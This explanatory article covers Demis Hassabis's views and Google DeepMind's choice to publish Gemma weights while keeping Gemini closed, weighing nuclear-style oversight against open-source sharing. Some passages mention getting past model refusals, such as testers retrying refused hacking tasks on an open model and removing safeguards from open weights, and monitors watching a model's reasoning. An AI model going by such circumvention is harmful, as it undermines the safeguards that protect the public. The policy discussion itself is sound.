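# Demis Hassabis and Google DeepMind on open models and international AI oversight

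## Hassabis, Google DeepMind and the two comparisons

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher and a co-founder of DeepMind, the London laboratory that has since become Google DeepMind, the main AI research unit of Google's parent company Alphabet. For several years he has argued that the most capable AI systems need international oversight, and that developers should be careful about what they release because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. Over the same period, Google DeepMind has let anyone download its Gemma models but has offered its stronger Gemini models only as a service. People who debate such choices tend to compare AI either with nuclear technology, which governments control by restricting access and inspecting facilities, or with open-source software, which programmers share freely.

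### Hassabis and his company

Hassabis began his career programming AI for games, studied computer science at Cambridge and then took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, on memory and imagination. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, covers this early career, and in it Hassabis describes himself as "first and foremost" a scientist. He founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in January 2014, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Nobel Prize Dialogue*. Two years later DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a world champion at the board game Go. In 2020 its AlphaFold 2 system learned to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, a problem biologists had worked on for fifty years. Hassabis received a quarter share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

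In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Brain, its other large AI research team, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit. In a message to staff, published by Google DeepMind (2023), he gave speed and closer collaboration as reasons for the merger, alongside safety. He ran the unit until 5 August 2026, when he became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced the change to employees. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over Google DeepMind as a senior vice president. According to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Kavukcuoglu reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and oversees Gemini's development. Peers, in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought the change was smaller than it looked because Kavukcuoglu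 had in practice already been running the unit.

The date still matters for reading what Hassabis has said, because his role changed in August 2026. Until then he was chief executive of a company that was deciding which models to publish. He now advises the people who make those decisions. *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (9to5Google, 2026) quotes notes to staff that give his brief as "strategic and global AGI matters". Hassabis defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. He told staff in August that he felt it was "close at hand". In the conversation with Manyika, published earlier that year, he had said that existing systems were not close to it, because they lacked real creativity and could stumble on elementary mathematics despite solving olympiad problems.

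### What a developer can release

A language model is a very long calculation. When somebody types a question, the computer turns the words into numbers, then multiplies and adds them with billions of other numbers, called weights, to work out which word is likely to come next. The weights are learned in training rather than written by programmers. A computer runs the model over an enormous quantity of text, compares each guess at the next word with the word that actually follows, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at the time, takes huge data centres. The result is a file containing the weights. A fairly small model with ten billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 20 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it.

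When a model is open-weight, its developer lets anyone download the weights. A hospital could run such a model on its own computers, so that no patient record leaves the building, and train it further on its own discharge letters. Someone else could use the same access to train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Open-source software goes further than open-weight models because its developers publish the source code, the instructions that programmers write and read, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and pass on the program. A programmer who notices a fault in an open-source web browser can find the faulty line, correct it and distribute the corrected version. If the hospital's model misreads a drug name, the hospital cannot correct it this way, because no single weight causes the error. Unless the developer has also published the training data and code, the hospital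 cannot find out what the model learned from or rebuild it. Hassabis, like many people in the field, usually says "open source" when he means open-weight models.

The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's computers. A lawyer can send the model a contract through a website and get back a summary, but cannot run it without the developer's servers or examine how it works inside. The developer can monitor and block requests, replace the model with a new version overnight, or close the lawyer's account.

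### The nuclear comparison

Those who make the nuclear comparison start from the fact that frontier AI is a dual-use technology, which can be used for good or harm. A model that helps one chemist design a medicine may help another design a poison. They conclude that few organisations should hold the most capable models and that outsiders should check on those few. Hassabis is also concerned about time. In his 2026 essay, which *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* quotes at length, he is confident that people can deal with the technical risks, but "only if we give ourselves the time and space", which he says the field is currently failing to do.

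People usually have in mind the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes the yearly cycle of its checks, which are called safeguards. A state signs an agreement with the agency and declares its nuclear material and facilities. Agency staff compare the declaration with everything else they know about the country, then plan the year's inspections. At the facility, inspectors check the operator's books against the state's report, then confirm that the material is there by counting and weighing items, measuring their radiation and sending small samples to a laboratory. The IAEA compares this work to auditing a bank. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. Inspectors may also take environmental samples, since traces of plutonium or highly enriched uranium can reveal work that the state never declared. In 2025, the agency carried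 out nearly 3,000 verifications in 191 states, with almost 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals, according to its figures in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that the agency aims to detect within one month if a state diverts a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount that could yield one bomb. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* explains that, under the agency's statute, inspectors who find a breach must report it to the director general, who must report it to the 35-member Board of Governors. If the board agrees that a breach has occurred, it must inform all member states, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

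Iran's case shows how much of this system works and where it fails. Inspectors found uranium traces at sites that Iran had not declared, and the agency spent years asking for an explanation. The board found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025 but did not vote to report it to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026). Murphy expected little to follow, since Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto action by the council. By then Iran had also kept inspectors away from the enrichment plants that Israel and the United States had bombed. Although the agency had lost track of Iran's enriched uranium, it could still say that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent before the attacks, enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

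No comparable figure could exist for a set of weights. Enriched uranium is radioactive, and making it takes large, conspicuous plants. A given kilogram can be in only one place at a time, so if a state removes some, its stock no longer matches its records. Copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, so an auditor would find nothing missing, and no detector would react to a memory stick carrying the copy. Inspectors could count AI's one scarce physical ingredient, the specialised chips that developers need in great numbers to train a frontier model. However, that count would reveal little about a model whose weights are already public, because running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it.

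The IAEA inspects least in the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). There it checks only selected facilities under voluntary offers, according to its account of safeguards in 2024. Chatham House points out that most of the leading AI laboratories are in the United States and China. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would therefore have the weakest rights in the two countries where it had most to inspect.

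The agency is also less of a pure gatekeeper than the comparison tends to imply. The IAEA's statute opens with the aim of spreading the benefits of atomic energy "throughout the world". Under the statute, the agency is to encourage the exchange of scientific information and help members obtain materials and equipment for peaceful projects, with particular regard to poorer regions. Countries get help with power stations and research, and the agency monitors the nuclear material. A similar bargain for AI would spread the uses of a model widely and leave the weights in few hands. Companies that sell closed models as a service already do roughly this, but there are no inspectors.

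### The open-source comparison

The rival claim is that AI will do more good, and perhaps less harm, if developers share it as programmers share open-source software. Supporters usually argue first that public code speeds up development, because nobody has to write the same thing twice and one user's improvements are available to all the others. Linux, the core of an operating system, began in 1991 as a student's hobby project and now runs in every Android phone. Supporters also expect public code to be safer, because people with no stake in hiding a flaw can look for it. They value independence too, since a customer who has the code can keep using it, or pay someone else to maintain it, if the original supplier raises its prices or closes down.

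Some people inside Google found this persuasive early on. The website techyes reproduces parts of a memo, leaked in 2023, in which a Google researcher wrote that open-source models were "quietly eating our lunch" and called them faster, easier to customise and more private than Google's own. Hassabis replied that he "would bet on us", citing Google and DeepMind's record of breakthroughs. His reply did not address whether everyone would be better off if the winner shared its models.

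Some benefits of open-source code carry over to open weights better than others. Independence carries over almost fully, because a hospital that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer does next. Much of the gain in speed does too, because others can adapt a published model without paying to train one. Scrutiny carries over less well. Outside researchers can run experiments on an open-weight model that a closed one does not allow, but they cannot read ten billion numbers as they would read a program. If they find a dangerous behaviour, the developer cannot make everyone who holds a copy install the corrected version. Open-source software has this last problem too, but an uncorrected model might be able to do more harm.

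Some of the better evidence for sharing comes from Hassabis's own career. After AlphaFold 2, his team predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute, put them in a free public database. More than two million people had used it by October 2024, according to Google DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis & John Jumper awarded Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (2024). This is a narrower kind of openness than publishing a general model's weights, because researchers can look up proteins in the database but can't make it perform other tasks.

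### Where CERN fits

Hassabis has named both the IAEA and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as models for AI. CERN's name comes from the French for a council for nuclear research, but European governments founded it in 1954 to build machines that no single country could afford, after scientists including Niels Bohr had lobbied for a joint laboratory. Around mid-2024, Chatham House counted 23 member states, each with one vote on the governing council. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped to design and build its largest accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, over a decade. CERN's founding convention rules out work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to make its results public.

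Like an open-source project, CERN publishes its work freely. It can do so partly because a paper on the Higgs boson doesn't give readers a weapon or a collider, and the member states control who uses the collider. In AI, the trained model can be both the research finding and the machine, contained in one file. A joint laboratory that trained a frontier model and strictly followed CERN's publication rule would release the model itself, which would be equivalent to handing over the collider.

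A CERN for AI would therefore have to decide what to make before deciding what to publish. Chatham House mainly considers a laboratory for safety research, which would produce tests and auditing tools that companies have little commercial reason to supply. It could release these without much worry. But it would probably not own the most capable models, so it would depend on companies for access. Chatham House reports a concern that giving the laboratory copies could spread those models before anyone had tested them properly. A laboratory that built its own frontier models would not depend on companies for access, but it would face the same decision about release that Google DeepMind faces now.

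An IAEA for AI would inspect the work of companies like Google, while a CERN for AI would do such work itself, as Google's partner or competitor. Someone can consistently support both, just as a physicist in the 1950s could support both a shared accelerator and uranium inspections. How a developer should treat its own model weights is less clear, because the nuclear comparison implies guarding them and the open-source comparison implies giving them away. Google DeepMind does some of each, which leaves open whether one organisation can act on both comparisons without contradiction.

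## Why released weights cannot be recalled, and what follows

Hassabis's case for guarding some models while sharing others depends on whether a developer can correct a mistake. He developed this argument in interviews over several years and became more definite about when it would start to matter.

### The interviews, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023, Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* quoted Hassabis praising the open version of AlphaFold for bringing "digital speed" to science, but denying that open sourcing is "a panacea". He wanted developers to analyse the risks before any release, open or closed. At the time he thought chatbots were still "somewhat toy demonstrations".

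In *Demis Hassabis*, a podcast interview from early 2024, Patel asked how Google would keep its weights secure, and Hassabis brought up open source himself. He listed AlphaFold, a weather-forecasting system and the transformer, the design behind modern language models, among the work Google had published. But for general-purpose models, he wanted supporters of open source to explain how they would stop criminals or rogue states from using the same systems for harm. "I don't know what the answer is to that," he said, and he had not heard a convincing one from people who wanted to open source everything.

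In *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis*, an August 2024 episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, Hassabis called open release a "one-way door" because a developer can cut off someone who misuses a closed model but cannot take back an open one. He still thought openness was almost always good, and that open release was safe enough for the models of the day. He expected that to change within two to four years, or once models could act more independently, and suggested that laboratories might openly release only models about a year behind the frontier.

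Hassabis raised the same worry twice in 2025. In February he told Axios (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*) that Google was a "huge proponent" of open source because sharing speeds up progress, then asked again how anyone would stop bad actors. A few months later, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he described the "really hard conundrum" of giving AI to people who want to cure diseases while keeping it from people who want to make toxins.

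By July 2026, Hassabis was warning that within 18 months open models beyond any government's control could have today's hacking abilities, along with far graver biological and nuclear ones, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. That would be about January 2028, which is within the window he gave on the podcast in 2024. He also stressed that the big laboratories' future closed models would bring their own risks.

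### The argument step by step

Put together, the interviews give an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Once other people have copied a model's weights, the developer cannot withdraw them.
2. The developer of a closed model can cut off anyone who misuses it.
3. General-purpose models are dual-use.
4. The harm that such models could do is growing.
5. A developer should therefore be very sure before publishing a model's weights.

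Suppose there is a probability p that people discover a serious misuse of a model after its release, and that this misuse does harm H each month. If the model is closed and its developer stops the misuse after one month, the expected loss is p × H. If the weights are public, the misuse continues for T months, until adequate defences are in place, and the expected loss is p × H × T. Publishing the weights is worthwhile only if the benefits beyond those of a closed service exceed the difference, p × H × (T − 1).

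Suppose a published model has a 1 per cent chance of being misused for three years. If it merely helps fraudsters write better emails, doing £1 million of harm a month, the extra expected cost of publishing is £350,000, and the benefits could easily outweigh that. If the misuse would do £10 billion of harm a month, the extra expected cost is £3.5 billion. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for a frontier model, but they show that the argument supports caution above some level of capability rather than a ban on open models. Hassabis takes the same view in his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which would exempt non-frontier models from the testing he proposes.

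### How much control a closed model gives

Few people dispute that an open release is permanent. After such a release, the developer's usual controls are "lost permanently", according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not help much once the weights are public. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply tried again a few times. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, also warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. Cost does not keep many people out either. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared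 with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from the US company Anthropic.

Access to a closed model can end quickly. In June 2026, a US export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, Axios reported, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating to have the freeze lifted.

However, a developer can cut off access only while it has the sole copy of the weights. Patel suggested to Hassabis that foreign agents might steal them and retrain the model for their own purposes. Hassabis replied that DeepMind had its own protections in addition to Google's, and that within three to five years he would also want air gaps, which separate computers from outside networks. In his 2026 essay, he still listed strong internal security and vetting key staff among the practices frontier laboratories should adopt. So he accepts that keeping a model closed is not enough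 to keep it safe. A theft would leave the developer unable to cut off access, as an open release does, although a government that stole a frontier model would probably not share it.

Rivals can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without stealing anything, by training a model on its answers, a method called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is much worse than the best US models at attacking software. If so, distillation may transfer some skills better than others.

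Another objection is that cutting someone off does not undo harm already done, which matters more for some kinds of harm than others. A gang that breaks into companies needs the model again for each new target, so closing its account may prevent the next attack. Someone who wants to make a pathogen may need only one good set of instructions, and the developer cannot recall those either. For biological weapons, the main advantage of a closed model is that its developer can block the first request and keep improving the filter. Hassabis had already told Axios in 2023 that developers could put protections "in place beforehand rather than just fixing them after the fact". Against this threat, such protections are a better answer than the power to shut a model down.

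### Added risk, defenders and power

Supporters of open release often reply that a model should be judged by how much harm it adds to what people can already do with other models. If a free model of the same ability exists, publishing another adds little, so H in the calculation above would be close to zero.

Hassabis has reasoned similarly. He told Perrigo that open models such as DeepSeek's were "pretty good", though not quite equal to the best closed ones, and that he thought of them as "commoditized" because "the whole world can use it for anything". He was defending Google's work with governments and militaries, but the same reasoning would allow Google to publish any model weaker than those already available.

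This reply does not help with the first open model to reach a dangerous level, since that model adds all of the new risk. It also allows the total risk to grow gradually, with each developer truthfully claiming to have added little to the previous release. The total does seem to be growing. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and solving problems with experiments in chemistry and biology. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. Test scores are an imperfect guide to real attacks, because AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders.

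Defenders can use open models too, without telling another company where their weaknesses lie. AISI adds that some safety research, including its own, requires access to weights. Hassabis partly answered this when he told Patel that academics and government institutes should be able to attack models to find their flaws, but would not necessarily need the weights. Access without the weights would allow much of the testing, but not experiments on a model's inner workings.

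Open models may help attackers more than defenders when attackers can move faster. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's open code before the updated version reaches users. An October 2026 report listed in *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone with the same model could have helped fix Firefox, but a fix protects people only after they install it.

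Another objection is that the few companies that hold the best models have power over everybody else, who depends on them. The freeze on Anthropic's models illustrates this dependence as well as control, because a business that relied on them could only wait. Hassabis shares some of this concern. In a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), he said that it would be wrong for only a few companies or nations to benefit from AI. He also pointed out that everyone can use roughly what the frontier laboratories have, with "a delay of just a few months". That access shares the benefits but does not give users the control that the objectors want, and he has not explained how a closed model could provide it.

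### The one-year rule and the release lag

A year's delay would give defenders time to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before everyone else had the same abilities. But a rule based only on a model's age doesn't fully fit Hassabis's argument, which depends on how dangerous the model is. If a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen appeared in January 2027, a developer following the rule could publish it in January 2028, even if no one had found a defence. A year may be enough time to repair a browser, but developing and stockpiling a vaccine could take much longer.

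The delay also depends on what competitors do. Suppose Google keeps a new capability closed for 12 months. If the best open-weight models from other developers trail the frontier by 15 months, the public gets the capability when Google releases it. If they trail by four months, the public gets it after four months, and Google's remaining eight months of waiting do not keep it from anyone.

Epoch AI estimated r across many kinds of task. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available, found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better, and counted the days since. The average was four months, or six when Epoch required the open model to have the higher score. An earlier estimate, from October 2025, was about three months.

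AISI tested models only on hacking, using 70 short tasks and simulated company networks, including one with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. On the long attack, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, found a longer overall lag between DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading US models, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that such differences arise partly because open models look closer to the frontier on public tests than on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

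| Estimate | What it compares | r, in months | Months by which rivals would beat Google's 12-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 (6 on the stricter test) | 8 (6) |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests of April 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 | 5 to 8 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 | 5 to 6 |
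| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests of various abilities | 8 to 10 | 2 to 4 |

All of these estimates are below 12 months, but they conflict on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the hacking gap, which was between 6 and 10 months for most of 2025, had narrowed, whereas Epoch's general estimate rose slightly. Kimi K3 has since beaten GLM-5.2 on CAISI's hacking tests. The true gap may be wider than the table suggests, because laboratories do not always release their strongest models and researchers can compare only those they can test.

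The lag also matters for interpreting Hassabis's 18-month warning. If open models reached dangerous biological and nuclear capabilities in January 2028, and trailed closed models by four to eight months, closed models would have reached those capabilities between about May and September 2027. Defenders would have to do most of their work after that, because they cannot test protections against a capability that does not yet exist.

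Google can still give defenders r months by keeping a frontier model closed. If it published the model on the day it finished training, the lag for everything the model could do would fall to zero. Google cannot extend that period to 12 months by itself, and any other frontier developer could end it early by publishing its own model. Hassabis described the problem at Stanford as a prisoners' dilemma, in which a company that takes longer to make a model safe gives an advantage to one that does not. Once rivals have published an equally capable model, Google would lose users and influence by waiting longer, without making the public much safer. A longer delay would require rules that also bind its rivals.

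## What Google releases openly and what it keeps closed

Google was releasing a growing family of open models, called Gemma, while Hassabis was asking how anyone would stop bad actors from using such models. The first models, with about two billion and seven billion weights, came out in February 2024. New generations followed in June 2024 and March 2025, and Gemma 4 came out on 2 April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemma* describes the family as lightweight models that share their underlying technology with Gemini, which Google has kept closed.

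### What Gemma runs on

Google first released Gemma 4 in four sizes, then added a fifth, with 12 billion weights, on 3 June. Lacombe and Martins (2026) presented it as a model for laptops in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*. The memory figures below come from the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), and most of the hardware details come from Google DeepMind's model card. The compressed versions store each weight less precisely, which saves memory but slightly reduces quality.

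| Model | Weights | Memory, full size | Memory, compressed | Intended hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2.3 billion, plus lookup tables | 4.6 GB | 0.8 GB | Phones and other small devices |
| E4B | 4.5 billion, plus lookup tables | 9 GB | 2.3 GB | Phones and other small devices |
| 12B | 12 billion | 24 GB | 7.7 GB | Laptops |
| 26B-A4B | 26 billion, of which about 4 billion work at a time | 52 GB | 16.2 GB | Home graphics cards and workstations |
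| 31B | 31 billion | 64 GB | 19.2 GB | Home graphics cards and workstations |

Google trained the 31B model on 10,240 of its own chips, but the compressed version fits on a single 24-gigabyte gaming graphics card.

Farabet and Lacombe announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* (August 2026) that Gemma had passed one billion downloads, up from 100 million in March 2025. The number of users is far smaller, since one company's automated system might download the same file every night.

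Google has since added specialised models. In October it released EmbeddingGemma 2, which turns text and images into numbers that a search program can compare. Dua and Schechter Vera (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, recommend the model where privacy matters. In December Google released CellGemma, a version of Gemma 4 that predicts how cells respond to drugs, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*. Two days later, *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) offered developers a model for building clinical tools that run on servers or offline devices.

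### Who can use Gemini

People use Gemini through Google's apps or pay to connect their own software to it. Google has become more selective about who gets the most capable versions first. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and fixing security flaws, and said it would offer the model only to governments and trusted partners because the technology is dual-use. In September, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) introduced the Fairwind Program, which gives similar groups limited access to Google's cyber defence tools.

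Google used the same programme for its next frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon. According to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), it withheld Argon from the public on 30 September. Trusted defenders got access first, to a version without guardrails against hacking, according to Zorz's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Google was still adjusting the guardrails for everyone else. It also had monitors that watched the model's reasoning and actions and could stop it if necessary.

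On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* access to the model for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Users had to pay for a subscription or pay by the token (a fragment of a word), at an introductory $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output. Both token prices were to double after November, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026).

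Defenders therefore had exclusive access to Argon for 13 days, far less than the year Hassabis suggested for open models. But they have a version that the public does not get.

### What the new licence gave up

Until Gemma 4, anyone who downloaded a Gemma model had to accept Google's terms of use. These banned certain uses, including fraud and writing malicious software, and Google could change the list later. Anyone who passed the model on had to impose the same bans on the next person. Some of the terms extended to models trained on Gemma's output to imitate it. If Google thought somebody had broken the rules, it could end the agreement, and that person then had to delete every copy. Google also reserved the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise".

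Google gave up all of these powers when it published Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. Apache 2.0 grants permission permanently and for any purpose. People who redistribute the model must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark any files they have changed. They get no right to use Google's trademarks, and anyone who sues over patents in the model loses the patent rights that came with it. Google could choose stricter terms for the next Gemma, but it could not apply them to copies of Gemma 4.

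If a company had built a tool for harassing journalists on Gemma 3, Google's lawyers could have ordered it to stop and delete the model, and a company with offices and customers might well have obeyed. With Gemma 4, they would have no contract to enforce, though the harassment might still be illegal. An anonymous criminal would have ignored Google's lawyers in either case. The old terms bound users legally, but Google had no technical way to disable a model running on a disconnected computer.

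So Google gave up some influence over businesses that respect contracts, but almost none over the people Hassabis worries about. The change also made Gemma easier to adopt, because companies' lawyers already know Apache 2.0 and don't have to worry that the rules will change. DeepSeek and other Chinese rivals were already publishing models on similarly generous terms.

### Is Gemma a year behind?

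Gemma 4's technology is much too new to meet Hassabis's one-year rule. Google developed the model from the research behind Gemini 3, which it launched in November 2025, only four and a half months before Gemma 4. But Hassabis was concerned with what people can do with a model, and a small model built with new methods does not necessarily have the abilities of a large one.

The scores below, all published by Google, allow a fairer test. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Humanity's Last Exam covers many more subjects at expert level, and MMMU Pro has questions about images such as charts and diagrams. The models could reason before answering but not search the web.

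| Model | Released | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam | MMMU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first version | March 2025 | 84.0% | 18.8% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, final version | June 2025 | 86.4% | 21.6% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 91.9% | 37.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 84.3% | 19.5% | 76.9% |

On the two tests of knowledge and reasoning, Gemma 4 31B falls between the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which puts it 10 to 12 months behind. On the image test it clearly beats the June 2025 version, so the gap there is under 10 months. The rule roughly holds for knowledge and reasoning but not for images. The real gap is probably wider, because open models tend to look stronger on public tests like these.

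A limit on size can produce a one-year lag even if nobody at Google was applying the rule. Google wanted models that fit on phones and laptops, and small models have been catching up with older, larger ones at about this pace. The smallest Gemma 4 model scored 43.4 per cent on GPQA Diamond, against 42.4 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, which came out 13 months earlier and has over ten times as many weights. The older model did not, however, have the newer one's reasoning mode.

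The size limit won't keep Gemma's abilities at a safe level either. If the pattern continued, a Gemma model released in October 2027 would be roughly as capable as Argon was when it went on general sale, and anyone could remove its guardrails.

For now, Gemma 4 adds little to what other open models can do. The technical report reproduces a ranking from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In June 2026, seven entries from Chinese open-weight developers ranked above Gemma 4 31B. One was GLM 5, which had been out since February and whose lead was within the margin of error. The top closed model, Claude Fable 5, was 57 points ahead of Gemma, which means that voters would prefer its answer about 58 per cent of the time. But GLM 5 has 744 billion weights and needs a rack of expensive hardware. Gemma's contribution is that people can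 run a model of fairly similar ability at home with no one monitoring them, which has both benefits and risks.

### Safety tests before release

According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, Gemma 4 went through the same safety evaluations as Gemini. Google's staff checked whether the models would produce child sexual abuse material, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit content, hate speech or harassment. They tested the models without the separate filters that normally screen a chatbot's answers, which makes sense because users of an open model can leave those filters out. They found few violations at any model size and improvements over Gemma 3 in every category, but the report's safety section gives no figures.

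These tests show how the model behaves as Google made it, but access to weights "allows removal of most safeguards", as Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledged. The most useful test of an open model would therefore be to remove its refusals and see how much it could help with a weapon or a break-in. The safety section does not describe such a test. In that section, Google does promise to monitor how people use the models, which it can do in public places such as code-sharing sites but not on a private computer.

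Google has published far more about Argon. The contents pages of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) list separate assessments of weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control, with outside testers for several of them. Some of the difference is reasonable because Argon is much more capable. Still, Google can correct a mistake with Argon after release.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its policy on severe risks, uses critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless Google took further precautions. The version published in April 2026 also introduced tracked capability levels, which Google DeepMind (2025) described in an update to its earlier announcement. The technical report commits Gemma 4 to the framework but gives no results for the model against any of these levels.

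Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework seems to depend more on what a model can do than on how Google releases it. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, a third-party summary of the previous version, says that Google may freely deploy a model that reaches none of the critical levels, and may publish weights if the benefits outweigh the risks. In practice, open release should be harder to justify once a model reaches a critical level, because one of the framework's main precautions is protecting the weights from theft, which is impossible once they are public. Google makes this judgement itself. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the latest version an improvement but criticises its limited external accountability.

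### Safety or business?

Google says it releases Gemma openly because doing so can spread the benefits of AI across society. The Gemma 4 report adds that Google will share models only when it is confident that the benefits "significantly outweigh foreseeable risks". Google's 2024 report on the first Gemma models acknowledged that the release was irreversible, but argued that it would barely change the overall risk because larger models were already available.

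A sceptic would say that Google releases models openly when doing so costs it little revenue, and keeps the ones it sells closed. Few customers who need Argon would settle for a model that fits on a laptop, so Gemma takes little revenue from Gemini. Publishing the small models also gives Google a supply of Android apps. In *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, Chou and Chang (2026) told Android programmers that Gemma 4 is the basis of Gemini Nano 4, Google's next model for phones, and that software they wrote for one would work on the other. Google also gives away less than it might seem, because it has to put a phone model's weights on millions of phones anyway, where a determined owner could try to extract them.

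This objection is hard to judge because a company would make nearly the same release decisions whether it cared about safety or profit. The most capable models are the most dangerous to publish and the most valuable to sell, while small models are safer and earn less. Anyone looking only at Gemma and Gemini could explain the whole pattern by either motive.

DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 less openly than AlphaFold 2. It published AlphaFold 2's code with the paper in 2021, and from January 2022 it allowed companies as well as academics to use the weights. AlphaFold 3 can also predict how proteins bind to DNA and to small molecules, including potential drugs. DeepMind described it in *Nature* in May 2024 but withheld the code. Scientists had to use a website that limited how many predictions they could make each day and which molecules they could try. Hundreds of them signed a letter of protest,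 partly because they could not check the work properly. In November 2024 DeepMind published the code and let academics apply for the weights, for non-commercial use only.

There was a safety case for caution, since a tool that helps design drugs might also help design toxins, and DeepMind had consulted biosecurity experts. But Alphabet also owns Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company founded by Hassabis, which was using AlphaFold 3. Pushmeet Kohli, one of the paper's authors, told *Nature* that DeepMind had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's commercial prospects. The eventual terms fit the commercial explanation better than the safety one. They excluded established drug companies, which would compete with Isomorphic but are unlikely to make toxins, while allowing academics anywhere to apply. The same month, researchers at MIT released a comparable model, Boltz-1, and allowed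 commercial use, after which DeepMind's restriction could do little to prevent misuse.

The cyber models are evidence for the opposite view. Google could probably have sold 3.5 Flash Cyber to many more customers in July 2026, but it restricted access and gave up some of that income. The loss may have been small, because an exclusive programme for governments is good advertising and a public hacking scandal would be expensive. Even so, safety explains the decision more simply than profit does. But Google was only deciding who could use a closed model, and was not proposing to publish the weights either way.

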